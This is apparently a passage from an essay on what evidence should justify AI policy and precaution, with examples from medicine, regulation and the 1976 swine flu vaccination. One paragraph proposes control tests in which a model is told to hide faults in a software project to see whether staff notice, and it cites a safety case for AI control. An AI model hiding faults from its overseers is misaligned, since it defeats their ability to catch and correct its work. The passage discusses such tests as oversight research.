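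The most useful study of oversight would run for at least a year and use old cases, so that no patient received the wrong treatment. Researchers would randomly vary how often the AI was wrong and whether its wrong answers came with convincing sources. They would also score the AI alone and report each reviewer's results separately, since a good average could hide a few people who approve nearly everything. Before the study began, the hospital would set a minimum share of errors that reviewers had to catch. If reviewers fell short, the hospital would add a second reader or stop using the system for that task. Green's proposal for government algorithms would similarly put the burden of proof on agencies.

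Researchers have tested people's resistance to persuasion most directly, and it has held up poorly, partly because developers can tune models to overcome it. The evidence on speed is mixed because most changes of opinion fade. The main gap is in evidence about ordinary use over a long period. Researchers could recruit several thousand volunteers to use a chatbot for six months, after warning them that it might favour one side of some issue. The chatbot would slightly favour one side for a random half of them. The researchers would then check whether those people noticed, and whether friends and newspapers cancelled out its influence.

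The trait behind Altman's claim about companionship could support the claim or undermine it. A good trial would last a year, recruit many people who were already lonely and include a group without a chatbot. To rule out a serious harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 lonely people in the chatbot group even if none were harmed, and more if the harm also occurs without chatbots. Such a trial would be expensive for a university but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Outside researchers should design the study and hold the data, because the company would have a stake in the result.

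The claim that people will stay in control fails the first test because it doesn't specify a trait, but researchers can still test parts of it. A company could instruct a model to hide faults in a software project and see whether staff notice, or switch off an important system without warning and see whether staff can keep working. Feakins and colleagues cite a sketch of a safety case for AI control, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, that companies could use to structure such exercises. Good results would apply only to systems about as capable as the one tested, and only if the system behaved the same way outside the test.

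No study is likely to justify relying on human nature alone to keep people in control. In the earlier table, a loss of 10,000 required 99.98 per cent confidence. With trials as the only evidence, showing a failure rate below one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 attempts without a failure. Nobody can run that many trials of a society handing its institutions to AI. The sensible response is to use several safeguards that don't all depend on the same people being alert.

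### Caution has costs, and alarms can be false

Critics of precaution are right that safeguards can do harm. The decision rule counts that harm in C, so a ban on a useful medical system may have a very high C and need much stronger grounds than a warning or a reporting requirement. These critics also say that officials constantly regulate dangers that don't exist, a claim Hansen and Tickner investigated for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

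Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected danger was absent. Only four cases qualified: a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, extra planting against a maize disease, and a mass vaccination against swine flu.

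About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks. One was acid rain. Wildavsky had described it as little or no threat to American forests, but a 1996 federal assessment found that it had damaged some sensitive ones. In another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The remaining cases included alarms that had led to no regulation, and measures that had reduced one risk but might have increased another.

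The 88 cases came largely from critics' lists, so four out of 88 is not the share of all regulations that prove unnecessary. The definition also favours precaution, because a rule against a doubtful danger isn't counted while the doubt lasts, even if it costs a lot in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones among the unsettled cases, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization has since found no link between phones and brain cancer. They also classed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. Still, opponents of precaution had good reason to look for clear examples, and they seem to have found few.

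Claims that a technology is harmful should meet the same tests as claims that people will adapt to it. Someone who wants to keep teenagers off social media should name the harm, measure it on current platforms, show which teenagers it affects and say what result would change their mind. Wertham's campaign against comics would have failed most of these tests. But if both sides must prove their case before anything changes, the technology stays on the market by default, which favours its sellers.

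Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give historical examples of this problem. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for better evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people identify and study AI's risks. One such rule would require companies to share data with independent researchers. It has a fairly low C and is useful whether or not the alarm turns out to be justified.

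### Evidence that comes only after release

Some harms are too rare to find in any trial a company could reasonably run. One example comes from the 1976 swine flu vaccination, which was a response to a false alarm. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated. The syndrome had affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than 1 in a million other people, according to Hansen and Tickner.

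By the rule of three, a trial would have needed 300,000 to 600,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. No trial could have been that large if the vaccine was to be ready before winter. But a member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic became more likely. Committee members who discussed the idea during a break thought distributing it would then take too long. The epidemic never came, and stockpiling would have avoided nearly all the side effects. If the epidemic had come, many people might have died because of the delay, so the decision was harder than it looks now.

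Safety problems often emerge even after drugs have passed their trials. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, under a program for serious diseases. The FDA later took safety action on 36, usually by adding a warning, and half of the first actions came within about 2.2 years. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The uncertainty of early approval can be worth accepting for someone with advanced cancer, but it is harder to accept in a product for healthy children.

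Regulators keep learning about treatments even after ordinary approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research finding that about a third of new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. So it would be unreasonable to demand that an AI developer discover every harm before release. But developers can decide beforehand what they will monitor, which result will make them stop, and who outside the company will see the figures.

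This approach works only if the developer can still withdraw the system. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it overnight. But if it publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so more of the evidence has to come before release.
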